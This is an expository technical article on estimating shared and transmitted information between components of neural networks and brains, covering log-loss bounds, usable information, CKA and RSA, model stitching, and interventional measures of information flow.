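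To estimate it, a researcher needs a predictor that outputs a probability distribution q(t|s) instead of a single guess. The predictor's log loss is the average of −log₂ q(t|s) over held-out inputs, and on average

log loss = h(T|S) + gap

The gap between the log loss of a predictor q and h(T|S) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of bits lost because q differs from the true distribution p. The divergence is never negative, so h(T) minus the log loss is at most I(S;T). *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) credits this lower bound to Barber and Agakov. The log loss must be measured on held-out data, because a predictor that has memorised its fitting inputs can have a loss below h(T|S) on them.

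The difficulty is that h(T) is usually unknown. The obvious remedy is to fit a second model that predicts the target without the source and use its loss instead. But that model has a gap of its own, so

loss without source − loss with source = I(S;T) + gap without source − gap with source

Mutual information can be estimated by subtracting the loss of a predictor that sees the input from the loss of one that doesn't. Each loss exceeds the entropy it estimates by some gap. If the true mutual information is 1 bit and the gaps are 0.2 bits with the input and 0.5 bits without it, the estimate is 1.3 bits. If the gaps are swapped, it is 0.7 bits. McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that such a difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

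They still recommend it, because guaranteed bounds have a worse problem. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a lower bound on shared information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. McAllester and Stratos prove that such a method will report at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 100,000 inputs, that limit is 28 nats, or 40 bits. Two hundred independent target units that each share 0.37 bits with the source share 74 bits in total, so nobody could certify that figure from 100,000 inputs without assumptions about the distribution.

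Comparing two sources for the same target is easier because the unknown h(T) cancels. The difference between the two log losses is then the difference in information about the target, apart from the two predictors' gaps.

### What an R² of 0.40 is worth

Most predictors in earlier sections output a single guess for each target unit. A guess becomes a distribution if we centre a normal curve on it and give the curve a variance equal to the predictor's mean squared error. The log loss is then ½ log₂(2πe × squared error). For a model that ignores the source, the same formula applies with the target's variance in place of the squared error. The difference between the two losses is

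−½ log₂(1 − R²)

bits per target dimension. An R² of 0.40 gives 0.37 bits and an R² of 0.55 gives 0.58. The scale stretches towards the top, so going from 0.40 to 0.55 is worth the same number of bits as going from 0.90 to 0.925.

The formula −½ log₂(1 − R²) gives the mutual information in bits if source and target are jointly normal and the predictor is the best linear one. If only the target is normal, the formula still gives a lower bound. Otherwise the result can be too high, because treating the target as normal overstates its entropy. Suppose source and target are single units that are each −1 or 1 equally often, and the R² between them is 0.40. They share 0.31 bits, but the formula gives 0.37. At an R² of 1 it gives infinity, although two such units can't share more than 1 bit. Foster and Grassberger (2010), in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, corrected a published claim of this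 kind and showed that any useful bound based on linear correlation depends on how each variable is distributed by itself. Units that output zero on most tokens are far from normal, so the formula can overestimate the information they share.

"Per target dimension" also hides two assumptions. One is that the target's dimensions are independent. If 200 target units are all copies of one number, and the source predicts each with an R² of 0.40, the total is 0.37 bits and not 74. The other is that the R² is equal across dimensions. If a target has two independent units of equal variance, and the source predicts one with an R² of 0.8 and the other not at all, the pooled R² is 0.4. The formula then gives 0.74 bits for the pair, while the correct sum is 1.16. For jointly normal activations, the exact formula is

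I(S;T) = ½ log₂(det Σ_T / det Σ_E)

where Σ_T is the covariance matrix of the target and Σ_E is that of the prediction errors.

### Noiseless networks

A trained network normally adds no noise, so the mutual information between its units is almost meaningless. Suppose a researcher runs 4,096 equally likely texts through a network, and each text produces a different value in unit A and a different value in unit B. The value of A then identifies the text, and the text determines B. The two units therefore share log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits whatever they compute, and they would in an untrained network too.

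Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) analyze the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that if the activation function is strictly increasing, this mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs, and for discrete inputs it equals the entropy of the input for almost any choice of weights. The same reasoning applies to the mutual information between two components, since each determines the input. Units that turn negative values into zero do give some different inputs the same activations, but a large layer of them will seldom do this for two texts.

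Earlier studies estimated this quantity during training by rounding each activation into bins, and reported that it fell, which they called compression. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation for one of these networks, which had 4,096 possible inputs, and found that with finer bins the curves flattened out at 12 bits. The true value could not have fallen. The binned estimate measured how tightly the activations of similar inputs clustered.

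They add a little random noise to every hidden unit, which makes the information finite. The information is then roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can still be told apart despite the noise. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left the number of errors at about 50, while 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. But the measured information depends on the amount of noise, and an accurate estimate took about 4 million samples even in their small networks.

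### Usable information

In an encrypted message, the plan is all there in Shannon's sense, since unlimited computation could recover it, but a reader without the key learns nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and define information relative to a stated class of predictors, V. Let H_V(T) be the lowest log loss that any predictor in V can reach without the source, and H_V(T|S) the lowest that any can reach with it. The usable information is

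I_V(S→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|S)

If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V consists of linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is R² times the target's variance, up to a choice of units. If the predictor also fits the error variance, the usable information about a single target unit is exactly −½ log₂(1 − R²), whatever the distribution of the activations. So 0.37 bits may be a wrong estimate of mutual information but still correctly measure how much a linear predictor with normal errors can extract. Finite data still adds error, because the fitted predictor is not the best one in its class. For linear predictors with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

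This means the commenter was right if "mutual information" means usable information for the predictor in question.

Suppose a target has 128 units, each −1 or 1 at random, and the source contains the same 128 values encrypted by a modern cipher with a fixed secret key. The source and target share 128 bits of mutual information, but a linear predictor scores zero, and so would any predictor that someone could train in practice. Decrypting the source would raise its usable information about the target from nearly zero to 128 bits, although no processing of the source can raise the mutual information. If the cipher instead only flipped the signs of a fixed set of units, linear regression would learn which signs to flip and score 1.

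Usable information can also depend on which variable is predicted from which. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. A class of predictors that includes the encryption algorithm can therefore predict the encrypted copy perfectly from the original, but it can't recover the original from the copy.

A network is unlikely to learn a cipher, but much simpler functions also defeat linear prediction. Suppose a and b are source units that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Neither unit says anything about the target alone, and the best linear predictor guesses ½ every time, for an R² of zero. Together they determine it, so they share 1 bit with it. Two hidden units are enough to extract that bit:

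t = max(0, a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1)

In the other direction, knowing the target leaves the averages of a and b at ½, so no predictor of any size can predict them with an R² above zero. The target still rules out two of the four combinations of a and b, which is 1 bit of information, and a predictor that outputs probabilities for the combinations would find it. R² misses this bit because it depends only on how well one can predict averages, and here the averages don't change.

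Linear prediction fails less badly when the units are mostly off. If a and b are each on for a tenth of the inputs, they are rarely on together, so the target is nearly a + b and a linear predictor scores 0.78. Many units in trained networks are rarely active, so linear prediction may do better on them than the textbook example suggests.

### Which predictor to use

The case for linear predictors is that components of a transformer read the residual stream through linear maps, so a linear predictor extracts roughly what another component can read in one step. A linear predictor also needs fewer inputs and does less computation. The second property limits Poskanzer and Anzellotti's objection that a powerful decoder may build the representation it is meant to detect.

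The case for larger predictors is strongest when a conclusion depends on a low score. The commenter's plan to understand two halves of a network separately depends on one, and a linear R² of zero does not rule out shared information, as the exclusive-or example shows. An auditor looking for hidden communication between modules would want the most powerful predictor they can train. But with enough power and data, a predictor's score would approach the mutual information between components of a deterministic network, and then almost every large component would predict almost every other.

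No single class of predictor suits measuring both shared information and shared representations, so it makes sense to choose two or three before looking at the scores and report the results for all of them. These could be a linear predictor, one with a single hidden layer and a much larger one. In the reply's layer 7 scenario, the rise from 40% towards 55% means that about 15% of the variance is in a form the small predictor can't use. If the larger predictor scores lower than the linear one on held-out data, it had too few inputs to train on, since it could have imitated the linear one.

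### Copies, rotations and containment

Sharing a representation, and not just information, requires a simple transformation between the two encodings. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, score this by fitting a predictor from a stated class in each direction and taking the lower of the two R² values. The class determines what "simple" means. It can be affine maps (linear maps plus a constant), or more strictly, rotations (including reflections) with one overall change of scale, or most strictly, rotations alone. Fitting the best rotation is called Procrustes analysis.

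Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often use two other measures, which fit no map at all. Both describe each component by how it arranges the inputs relative to one another. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, set out how they work. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, once in each component, and correlates the two lists of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. In its linear form, for centred activation tables X and Y,

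CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same up to rotation and scale.

Five made-up cases show how the measures differ. All source units are independent, and the scores are for unlimited data. The rotation column allows one change of scale and pads the smaller component with zeros.

| Target | Linear, source to target | Linear, target to source | Rotation and scale | CKA |
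|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated copy of the source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy of two equal units, one multiplied by 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Copy of 10 of the source's 100 units | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10 units, 3 of them copies of units in a 10-unit source | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Encrypted copy of the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing units one at a time would miss the rotated copy. If the rotation is by 45 degrees in two dimensions, each target unit is an equal mixture of two source units, and its R² with either is only 0.5.

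The rows for 10 units out of 100 and for 3 out of 10 have nearly the same CKA, 0.32 and 0.30, but in the first the source contains everything in the target and much else, while in the second each component's contents are mostly private. A researcher looking for module boundaries needs to distinguish these cases, and the two linear scores do so easily. This seems a good reason to report both directions instead of only the lower score or a single symmetric one.

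Linear prediction ignores stretching, which can be a fault as well as a strength. Multiplying a direction by 10 doesn't change a linear score, but it can greatly affect a later component that reads the stream through fixed weights. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes more generally that ridge regression can absorb changes that still affect RSA and CKA. It also proves that canonical versions of RSA and CKA, which first remove differences of scale and redundant features, nearly agree when two representations are almost perfectly aligned, but need not agree otherwise.

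Almudévar and Ortega tested how closely the standard measures follow prediction scores across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image-recognition networks. Affine maps always scored highest and pure rotations lowest, as they must when each class of maps contains the next. In plain fully connected networks, scores for rotation with scaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% of that in RSA. They conclude that CKA and RSA estimate the information usable by predictors that can only rotate and rescale. This reasonably describes trends across many pairs but can mislead for a single pair, as in the table's 0.10 against 0.32. They did not test transformers, whose residual streams often have a few directions of very large variance.

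CKA is especially sensitive to high-variance directions because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. In the earlier example, one of a component's 1,000 directions has a variance of 9,000, and predicting that direction alone gives a pooled R² of 0.90. If two such components share only that direction, their CKA is 0.99999.

### What rotation hides

A score that treats a rotated copy of a representation as identical to the original can't show how a component divides work among its units. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Half of them had an extra training objective that pushed hidden neurons to specialise in one digit each. Both kinds of network reached an accuracy of about 98.5%. Averaged over 20 training runs, CKA was 0.976 for both kinds,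 and RSA was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones.

The neurons were organised quite differently, though. Similarity to the ordinary networks fell from 0.96 to 0.50 on a measure that compares how neurons relate to one another instead of how inputs do. Neurons that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to each other. The specialised networks did slightly worse on heavily blurred images, averaging 28% accuracy against 32%.

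This matters for anyone looking for modules among units, since the specialised networks have about ten modules in a hidden layer and the ordinary ones don't. Linear regression between whole layers has the same limitation. To study units, a researcher has to predict from groups of units and compare the groups' scores.

### Similarity by chance

RSA and CKA have no fitted weights that could overfit, but they still give scores well above zero for unrelated components when the researcher uses few inputs. If both components have d independent units of equal variance and the researcher uses n inputs, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). For two unrelated components of 500 units, that is about 0.33 with 1,000 inputs and about 0.01 with 50,000.

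*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined how much chance similarity had distorted a well-known result. Huh and colleagues had proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge, even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. Their evidence came from comparing models on 1,024 captioned images. More capable language models tend to be wider, with up to eight times as many units as there were images, so their chance scores are higher. They also tend to have more layers, and the original analysis reported the best score over all pairs of layers, which rises with the number of pairs.

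Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions 200 times and repeated the whole analysis each time, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They set the new zero at the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceeded, and kept perfect similarity at 1. If that level is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and anything below 0.5 becomes zero. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39.

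A simpler measure counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours two models have in common. The overlap expected by chance is about 1%, whatever the width of the models, and the measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them. They say the trend in CKA largely disappeared, which is a little strong for a correlation of 0.45, but the original 0.86 was clearly inflated.

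Within a single network, running more inputs removes most of this problem, but it doesn't settle which inputs to use. Khaous and Wisniewski studied this choice with vowels, whose true arrangement is known independently from the resonances of the vocal tract. They used RSA to compare 27 representations of speech with that arrangement in 15 languages. Trained speech and audio models scored a median of 0.90 and simple spectral features 0.85, a small gap of about 0.05. Changing which vowels they compared, while keeping the number fixed, moved this gap by 0.146 on average, but changing the number from 5 to 28 moved it by only 0.005. Switching from RSA to CKA or Procrustes gave a gap of the same sign and a similar size.

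The same study shows why baselines other than shuffling are worth having. Networks with random weights had a median score of 0.50, and a network trained only on images scored 0.33. An architecture alone can produce much of the similarity between two components, which shuffled data would not reveal.

### Stitching

A stitching test checks whether one network can use another's activations. The researcher takes the early layers of a sender network and the late layers of a receiver, freezes both, and trains a small map, usually linear, to join them. If the combined network is as accurate as the original receiver, researchers usually conclude that the two networks represent similar information.

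Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, give good reasons to doubt this. They trained a receiver to recognise grey handwritten digits, with 99.0% accuracy, and a sender to name the colour of patches that contained no digit. They then trained the stitch on the coloured patches, with one colour standing for each of the ten classes. The combined network scored 100% at every layer they tried. They also replaced the sender with random noise, clustered around ten random points, and could stitch that into a digit network too.

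The stitch succeeds because the sender and receiver can each separate ten groups, so the map only has to send each of the sender's groups to a place that the receiver gives the right label. The test establishes that the sender's activations separate the classes, but not that the two networks share a representation of them. Almudévar and Ortega conclude from theory that two representations support the same tasks if each can reconstruct the other, but that two representations can support the same task while differing in everything the task doesn't need. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that a measure of kernel alignment bounds the error after stitching, but not that low error after stitching implies alignment.

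One alternative is to train the map to reproduce the receiver's activations for the same input, which is ordinary prediction of a target from a source. This would reveal the colour network's missing information. Even when every digit has its own background colour, colour predicts the digit but not how it was written, so the R² would be below 1. However, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that matching activations can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that later layers ignore, while matching outputs can be too lenient. It proposes matching the receiver's activations at every layer from the stitch to the one before the output.

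A researcher can also fit the map on activations and score it on the network's outputs. In *Directly interfacing brain and deep networks exposes non-hierarchical visual processing*, Sexton and Love (2021) fitted a linear map from recorded brain activity to one layer of an image-recognition network, fed in the mapped activity for held-out images, and checked what the network recognised. Studies based on shared variance had matched early visual areas to early layers and late areas to late layers. In this test, activity from every area, even the primary visual cortex, drove the network best when mapped to a late layer.

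Sexton and Love infer that all these areas contain advanced information about objects, perhaps sent back from later areas. Their reanalysis of one of the data sets still found the older pattern in the shared variance, so the two scores measure different things. But part of the result has a less interesting possible explanation. Activity fed into a late layer needs to carry little more than the object's category, while activity fed into an early layer has to be accurate in fine detail and survive many further steps of processing. Noisy recordings from any area would then do better through late layers.

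Inside a transformer, the equivalent is to predict an attention head's output from another component, replace the real output with the prediction, and measure how much the model's next-token loss increases. Yom Din and colleagues did something similar with whole residual streams. A researcher should compare the increase caused by the prediction with the increase caused by replacing the head's output with its average. If the average raises the loss by 0.10 and the prediction raises it by 0.02, the prediction has recovered 80% of the head's contribution, even if its R² is only 0.4. If a prediction with an R² of 0.9 recovered almost none of that contribution, the predictor would have captured the high-variance directions but missed the ones the model relies on.

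## Shared information and information sent from one part to another

A good held-out score makes it tempting to conclude that the source sends information to the target. That conclusion depends on four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. The source's activations predict the target's on inputs that played no part in the fitting.
2. Source and target are statistically dependent on inputs of that kind.
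3. They are dependent because one influences the other.
4. The influence runs from source to target.

If the fitting and test data are cleanly separated, successful prediction justifies concluding that the two components are statistically dependent. In most artificial networks, the direction of any influence is also easy to determine, because signals run only from earlier layers to later ones. It is harder to determine in brains, where areas such as V1 and V2 send signals both ways. Inferring that influence explains the dependence is less secure, because a common cause can produce any score up to 1 without a signal passing between the two components.

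### Counting ducks and shadows

A network trained to count the ducks and the shadows in a photograph might develop two separate tracks, one for each count, with no connection between them. A measure of the information exchanged between these tracks should be zero. But many of the shadows in the photographs belong to ducks, so activity in each track helps predict activity in the other.

Suppose the number of shadows is the number of ducks plus the number of other objects that cast shadows, and these two numbers are independent and have equal variance. Each track's output then predicts the other's with an R² of 0.5. Collecting more data doesn't lower this score, because the correlation is a real property of the photographs. If the researcher picks photographs in which the numbers of ducks and shadows are unrelated, the score drops to zero, even though the network's weights haven't changed.

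### Why subtracting the input fails

The obvious remedy is to remove whatever source and target share through the input, X, and count the rest as transmission. That means taking the information that source and target share and subtracting the part that all three have in common, which leaves

I(S;T) − I(S;T;X) = I(S;T|X)

The conditional mutual information I(S;T|X) is the information that source S and target T share once the input X is known. A trained network is deterministic, so the input fixes every activation. Knowing the source then can't reduce uncertainty about the target, and I(S;T|X) is zero for every pair of components. Zero is correct in the example of ducks and shadows, but the measure is also zero when the source does send information to the target.

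Suppose the input is 345,789. The source divides it by three to get 115,263, and the target adds that to the original number to get 461,052. The target uses what the source sends, but the measure is still zero because anyone who knows the input could work out the rest.

Shannon's measure of information doesn't account for the computation a receiver needs to work something out. Suppose Bob has the number 659,011,734,457 and Christine tells him its prime factors, 31, 53 and 401,102,699. The number already determines its factors, so in Shannon's sense her message contains no information for Bob. But unless he has already factorised the number himself, he learns something from the message.

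Usable information, which counts only what a stated class of predictors can extract, solves part of this problem. A researcher could fit one predictor on the input alone and another on the input plus the source's activations, both too weak to factorise large numbers. If the source contains the factors, adding its activations improves the prediction of the target. This handles Bob's case, but not two unconnected components that each compute the factors separately. Each would still improve the prediction of the other, because the predictor can't distinguish a result the target received from one it computed itself.

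### Imposing values on the source

The alternative is to change the source and watch the target. Researchers trying to define modularity in neural networks have proposed a measure based on this idea. It requires running the network over the training data and recording how often the source takes each value, then running it over the same data again with the source set to values drawn from that record, regardless of the input. The measure is

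I(S→T) = Σ P(s) P(t | do(S = s)) log₂ [P(t | do(S = s)) / P(t)]

summed over all values s and t. Ordinary mutual information has the same formula, except that it uses the probability of t when the source happens to take the value s. Here it is the probability of t when someone sets the source to s, which is what "do" means in causal inference. For the ducks and shadows the measure is zero, because changing one track's activations does nothing to the other's. If a network passes prime factors from one component to another, it is positive, because imposing the wrong factors changes what the receiving component does.

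The proposers had no proof that the measure was right, and had checked it only on a thought experiment about coin tosses. They were least sure which values to impose and how often to impose each one, and suggested starting with the source's ordinary distribution. They also didn't know how to apply the measure when two modules span several layers and exchange signals in both directions.

It is also hard to estimate. The plan was to sort each unit's activation into about ten bins and count how often each combination occurs. With 20 units there are about 10²⁰ combinations, so nearly every input would produce a different one. To avoid mistaking these differences for information, a researcher would have to run every imposed value on every input, which for 100,000 inputs means 10 billion runs.

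Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had already defined a very similar measure. Their formula uses the average of P(t | do(S = s)) over the imposed values, whereas the formula above uses P(t), the ordinary probability of the target's value. The difference matters in one of their examples, where W is a coin toss, X and Y each copy it, and Z is the exclusive-or of X and Y, so it is 1 only when they differ. Ordinarily, X and Y never differ and Z is always 0. Imposing random values on X makes Z equal 1 half the time. Since Z = 1 has an ordinary probability of zero, the formula above divides by zero and the measure is infinite.

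Ay and Polani's version stays finite, but its value depends on whether Y is held fixed. If the researcher sets only X, Z is equally likely to take either value whatever X is, so the flow from X to Z is zero. If the researcher also holds Y fixed, the flow is 1 bit. In the same example, X and Y share 1 bit of mutual information, but the flow between them is zero.

Another of their examples shows that observation alone can't determine how much information flows from X to Z. X and Y again copy the same coin toss. In one version of the network, Z copies X. In another, Z copies X when X and Y agree, and takes the value of a new coin toss when they don't. X and Y always agree unless someone intervenes, so the two versions produce exactly the same data, and no predictor could use recordings to distinguish them. But with Y held fixed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the version that always copies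 and about 0.31 bits in the other.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that replacing the imposed values in Ay and Polani's formula with observed ones reduces it to ordinary mutual information. It also warns against confusing the measure with transfer entropy and directed information, which sound causal but use no intervention and apply only to time series.

To measure only the direct flow between two components, a researcher also has to set the values of enough other components to block every indirect path, as *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) explains. For an attention head in layer 5 and another in layer 9, the researcher changes the earlier head while holding layers 6 to 8 at their ordinary values. Otherwise the measured flow includes any information that reaches the later head through those layers.

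### Trial-to-trial variation and its substitutes

Neuroscientists can learn more by observation, because brain responses vary from trial to trial. After Semedo and colleagues subtracted the average response to the stripes, the stripes could not account for what V1 still predicted in V2. But subtraction doesn't remove fluctuations that both areas receive from a third area. Liu, Sacks and Golub (2025), in *Accurate Identification of Communication Between Multiple Interacting Neural Populations*, also object that this method makes strong assumptions about what outside inputs contain and where they go.

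In a deterministic network, subtracting the average response to a text leaves zero. There are three possible substitutes.

**Variation among inputs of one class.** A researcher can treat different texts on the same topic as repeated trials and subtract the topic average. Suppose the source and target are single units that respond in the same way to topic and sentence length. In each unit, topic accounts for 60% of the variance, sentence length for 30%, and variation private to the unit for 10%. The R² between them is 0.81, and it is still 0.56 after subtracting the topic averages, because sentence length varies within topics and drives both units. The method removes only the common cause that defines the class, whereas repeated trials hold the whole stimulus constant.

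**Injected noise.** The researcher adds random numbers to the source's activations and looks for traces of them in the target. The noise is independent of the input, so any trace must have come through the source. Ay and Polani compare this to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. Noise added to an earlier layer reaches both source and target and becomes a common cause, which recreates the ambiguity of brain recordings.

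If the network is deterministic, the researcher can run each text with and without the noise added to the source, and any difference in the target is due to the noise. If the target adds w times the source to its other inputs, noise η changes the target by wη. The noise predicts this change with an R² of 1 even if w is 0.001, so the researcher should report the size of the change relative to the target's usual variation rather than R².

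Ay and Polani warn that the analogy with dye is imperfect, because flows of water add up and flows of information don't. Suppose the source's value s is usually below 5 but reaches 12 on a few texts, and the target outputs max(0, s − 10). Adding slight noise to s doesn't change the output on most texts, so the source seems to send almost nothing. Noise large enough to regularly push s past 10 puts the target in a state it otherwise rarely enters.

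With **swapped activations**, the researcher runs the network on one text but replaces the source's activations with those recorded on another. This is a practical way to carry out the imposed-value measure because every imposed value is one the source takes on some text, and the researcher doesn't have to model the distribution.

Replacing the source's activations with those from another text may create a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. If the source's activations come from a French text and everything else from an English one, a change in the target may reflect the mismatch more than any signal that normally passes. Swapping between texts that differ in one respect, such as which of two names comes first, reduces the mismatch, but then the result covers only that difference. Swaps among English texts also give no information about a component that is active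 only on French.

### A low score between connected networks

A signal can also pass between modules without producing a high prediction score. In *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, Gozel and Doiron (2024) simulated a sender and a receiver network, each with 40,000 excitatory and 10,000 inhibitory spiking neurons. Connections ran only from the sender to the receiver. Gozel and Doiron sampled 50 neurons from each network, counted spikes in 50-millisecond bins, and used cross-validated reduced-rank regression to predict the receiver's activity from the sender's.

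They then made the inhibition inside one of the networks either reach further or last longer. Both changes cause a network to generate large-scale patterns of its own. When the sender generated these patterns, they travelled to the receiver and the score rose. When the receiver generated them, the score fell, although the connections between the two networks had not changed. The estimated rank rose and fell with the score.

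The score fell for a different reason in each case. To test whether the mapping was linear, Gozel and Doiron drove one half of a network with input at 7 spikes per second and the other half at 3, then swapped the rates. They added the two responses and compared the sum with the response to a uniform 10 spikes per second. In a linear network, the sum would equal that response. With far-reaching inhibition, they differed by an average of 5.3 spikes per second per neuron, against 1.1 with long-lasting inhibition. So with far-reaching inhibition the sender was still driving the receiver, but in a way that linear regression could not detect.

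In the other test, they replayed identical sender activity to the receiver twice, changing only the starting voltages of the receiver's neurons. With far-reaching inhibition, the overall pattern in the receiver was the same both times. With long-lasting inhibition, the two runs diverged, so part of the receiver's large-scale activity didn't come from the sender and acted as noise in the regression.

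A deterministic feedforward network can't diverge like this, but its mappings are often nonlinear. Variance from other components also has much the same effect as the receiver's own patterns. Suppose the target is the sum of the source, with variance 1, and an independent contribution from other components. The source predicts the target with an R² of 0.5 if that contribution has variance 1, but only 0.1 if it has variance 9, although the source sends the same signal in both cases.

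In simulations with far-reaching inhibition, the prediction score distinguished patterns the receiver generated from patterns it inherited from the sender. Recording the receiver alone would not distinguish them, because its activity had few dimensions in both cases.

Celotto, Sooter and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations*, call the directions that reduced-rank regression finds "additive interaction subspaces" instead of "communication subspaces", because a regression between activity at the same moment measures how two populations vary together, not whether one transmits anything to the other. They add that repeating the regression with source and target swapped does not establish which population transmits to the other either.

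The method can also miss effects that are not additive. In one of their simulations, a third variable, the modulator, multiplied the effect of one source unit on the target, and regression from that unit alone scored zero however strong the effect was. If the modulator is positive as often as it is negative, the source raises the target as often as it lowers it, so the average slope is zero. Something similar could happen in a transformer, where attention weights multiply what a head passes on, but attention weights are never negative, so some average slope would usually remain.

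Celotto and colleagues also regress the modulator out of both populations before relating them. In simulations where the modulator drove both populations, skipping this step made the regression between them overestimate the number of shared dimensions.

### Following a message through a network

"Sending information" can also mean that information about one particular thing travels through a system. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) study this sense in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*. They pick a message M, such as which picture an animal saw, and ask which connections carry information about it. They require that if no connection carries information about M at one moment, none carries it later.

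Under the simplest definition, a connection carries information about M if its activity depends statistically on M. This definition breaks the requirement because information can seem to vanish and reappear. Suppose M and Z are independent fair coin tosses, and one connection carries their exclusive-or while another carries Z. Neither connection's activity alone depends on M, but a unit that receives both can recover M.

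Considering each connection together with one other would solve this case, but not one where the network mixes M with two coin tosses and sends each toss separately. Considering each connection together with all the others fails if the network sends every signal twice, because the others then already reveal M and the connection adds nothing. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore say that a connection E carries information about M if there is some set E′ of other connections, possibly empty, for which

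I(M; X(E) | X(E′)) > 0

where X(E) is what the connection transmits. They prove that if an output depends on M, an unbroken path of such connections leads back to where M entered.

One drawback is that, in the coin-toss example, the connection carrying Z also counts, though nothing computed Z from M. In a follow-up, *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover compare the definition with a counterfactual standard, under which a transmission counts if changing M alone could change it. By that standard, the exclusive-or counts and Z does not. They prove that no definition based on observation can both guarantee unbroken paths and always match this standard.

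Suppose a unit receives a bit M, generates a random bit Z by a fair coin toss, and sends the exclusive-or of M and Z along its left connection and Z along its right. A second unit does the same with left and right exchanged. In both cases each signal alone is a fair coin toss and the two together determine M, so the joint distribution of M and the two signals is the same. A definition based only on recordings must therefore treat the two cases alike. It must count at least one connection as carrying information about M, because otherwise the path from input to output would be broken, but any connection it counts carries only Z in one of the two cases.

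Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, applied the definition to trained artificial networks. The networks are deterministic, but M is a property of the input, so it still varies across inputs. A unit sends the same activation along all its outgoing connections, so they measured the flow for each unit and multiplied it by the size of a connection's weight to get the flow on that connection. They took a unit's flow to be the largest value of the conditional information over all sets of other units in the layer. This is feasible only for tiny layers, since a unit in a layer of 20 has 524,288 such sets.

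They estimated the information with held-out prediction. Here M is a yes-or-no property that is true half the time, and a classifier guesses it from a set of activations. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on new data, the activations contain at least 0.53 bits about M. Each conditional amount is the difference between two such lower bounds, so it is not itself a lower bound, for the reason McAllester and Stratos gave.

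Venkatesh and colleagues tracked two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute such as sex, which the output ideally would not reflect. They deleted each connection in turn and measured the effect on the network's accuracy and bias. In networks with three hidden units, trained on synthetic data, deleting connections with more flow tended to have a larger effect, but the relation was loose, and a straight line explained only a small part of the variation. Some relation would probably appear even if the flow estimates were poor, because the measure includes the connection's weight and deleting a large weight tends to matter more anyway.

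The more useful test used flows to guide edits. Venkatesh and colleagues gradually weakened the units or connections with the most flow about the protected attribute relative to flow about the label, which reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. Choosing by the opposite ratio increased bias. Networks trained on US census data gave broadly similar results. In a network with five hidden layers of six units each, trained on handwritten digits, weakening by flow still worked, but the flow through a single connection did little to predict the effect of deleting it. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that one connection hardly matters in a network of that size, which is tiny compared with a language model.

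They also give two reasons why flow and effect can differ in principle. A unit may contain a lot of information about M, but if all its outgoing weights are zero, deleting it changes nothing. A unit may also act as a gate. Suppose W is 0 or −2 at random, M is 0 or 1, and the next unit computes max(0, M + W). The output equals M when W is 0, and is 0 otherwise. W contains no information about M, but deleting it makes the output always equal M.

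### A model checked against perturbations

Liu and colleagues' MR-LFADS models several brain regions at once, each with a recurrent network, which has an internal state that changes over time. Each region receives messages computed from the other regions' activity, and may also receive inputs from unrecorded regions. The training objective penalises these inputs ten times as heavily as messages, so the model uses them mainly for activity that messages can't explain.

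The 37 artificial datasets used to test MR-LFADS came from networks whose communication was known. In one network, each of three regions had to remember its own stimulus and a delayed signal from another region. Models that received all the stimuli directly could reproduce the activity while inferring little or no communication, because the stimuli already contained the information the regions sent one another. Across 35 randomly configured networks, MR-LFADS identified which regions sent signals to which more accurately than reduced-rank regression and two established models of how activity changes over time.

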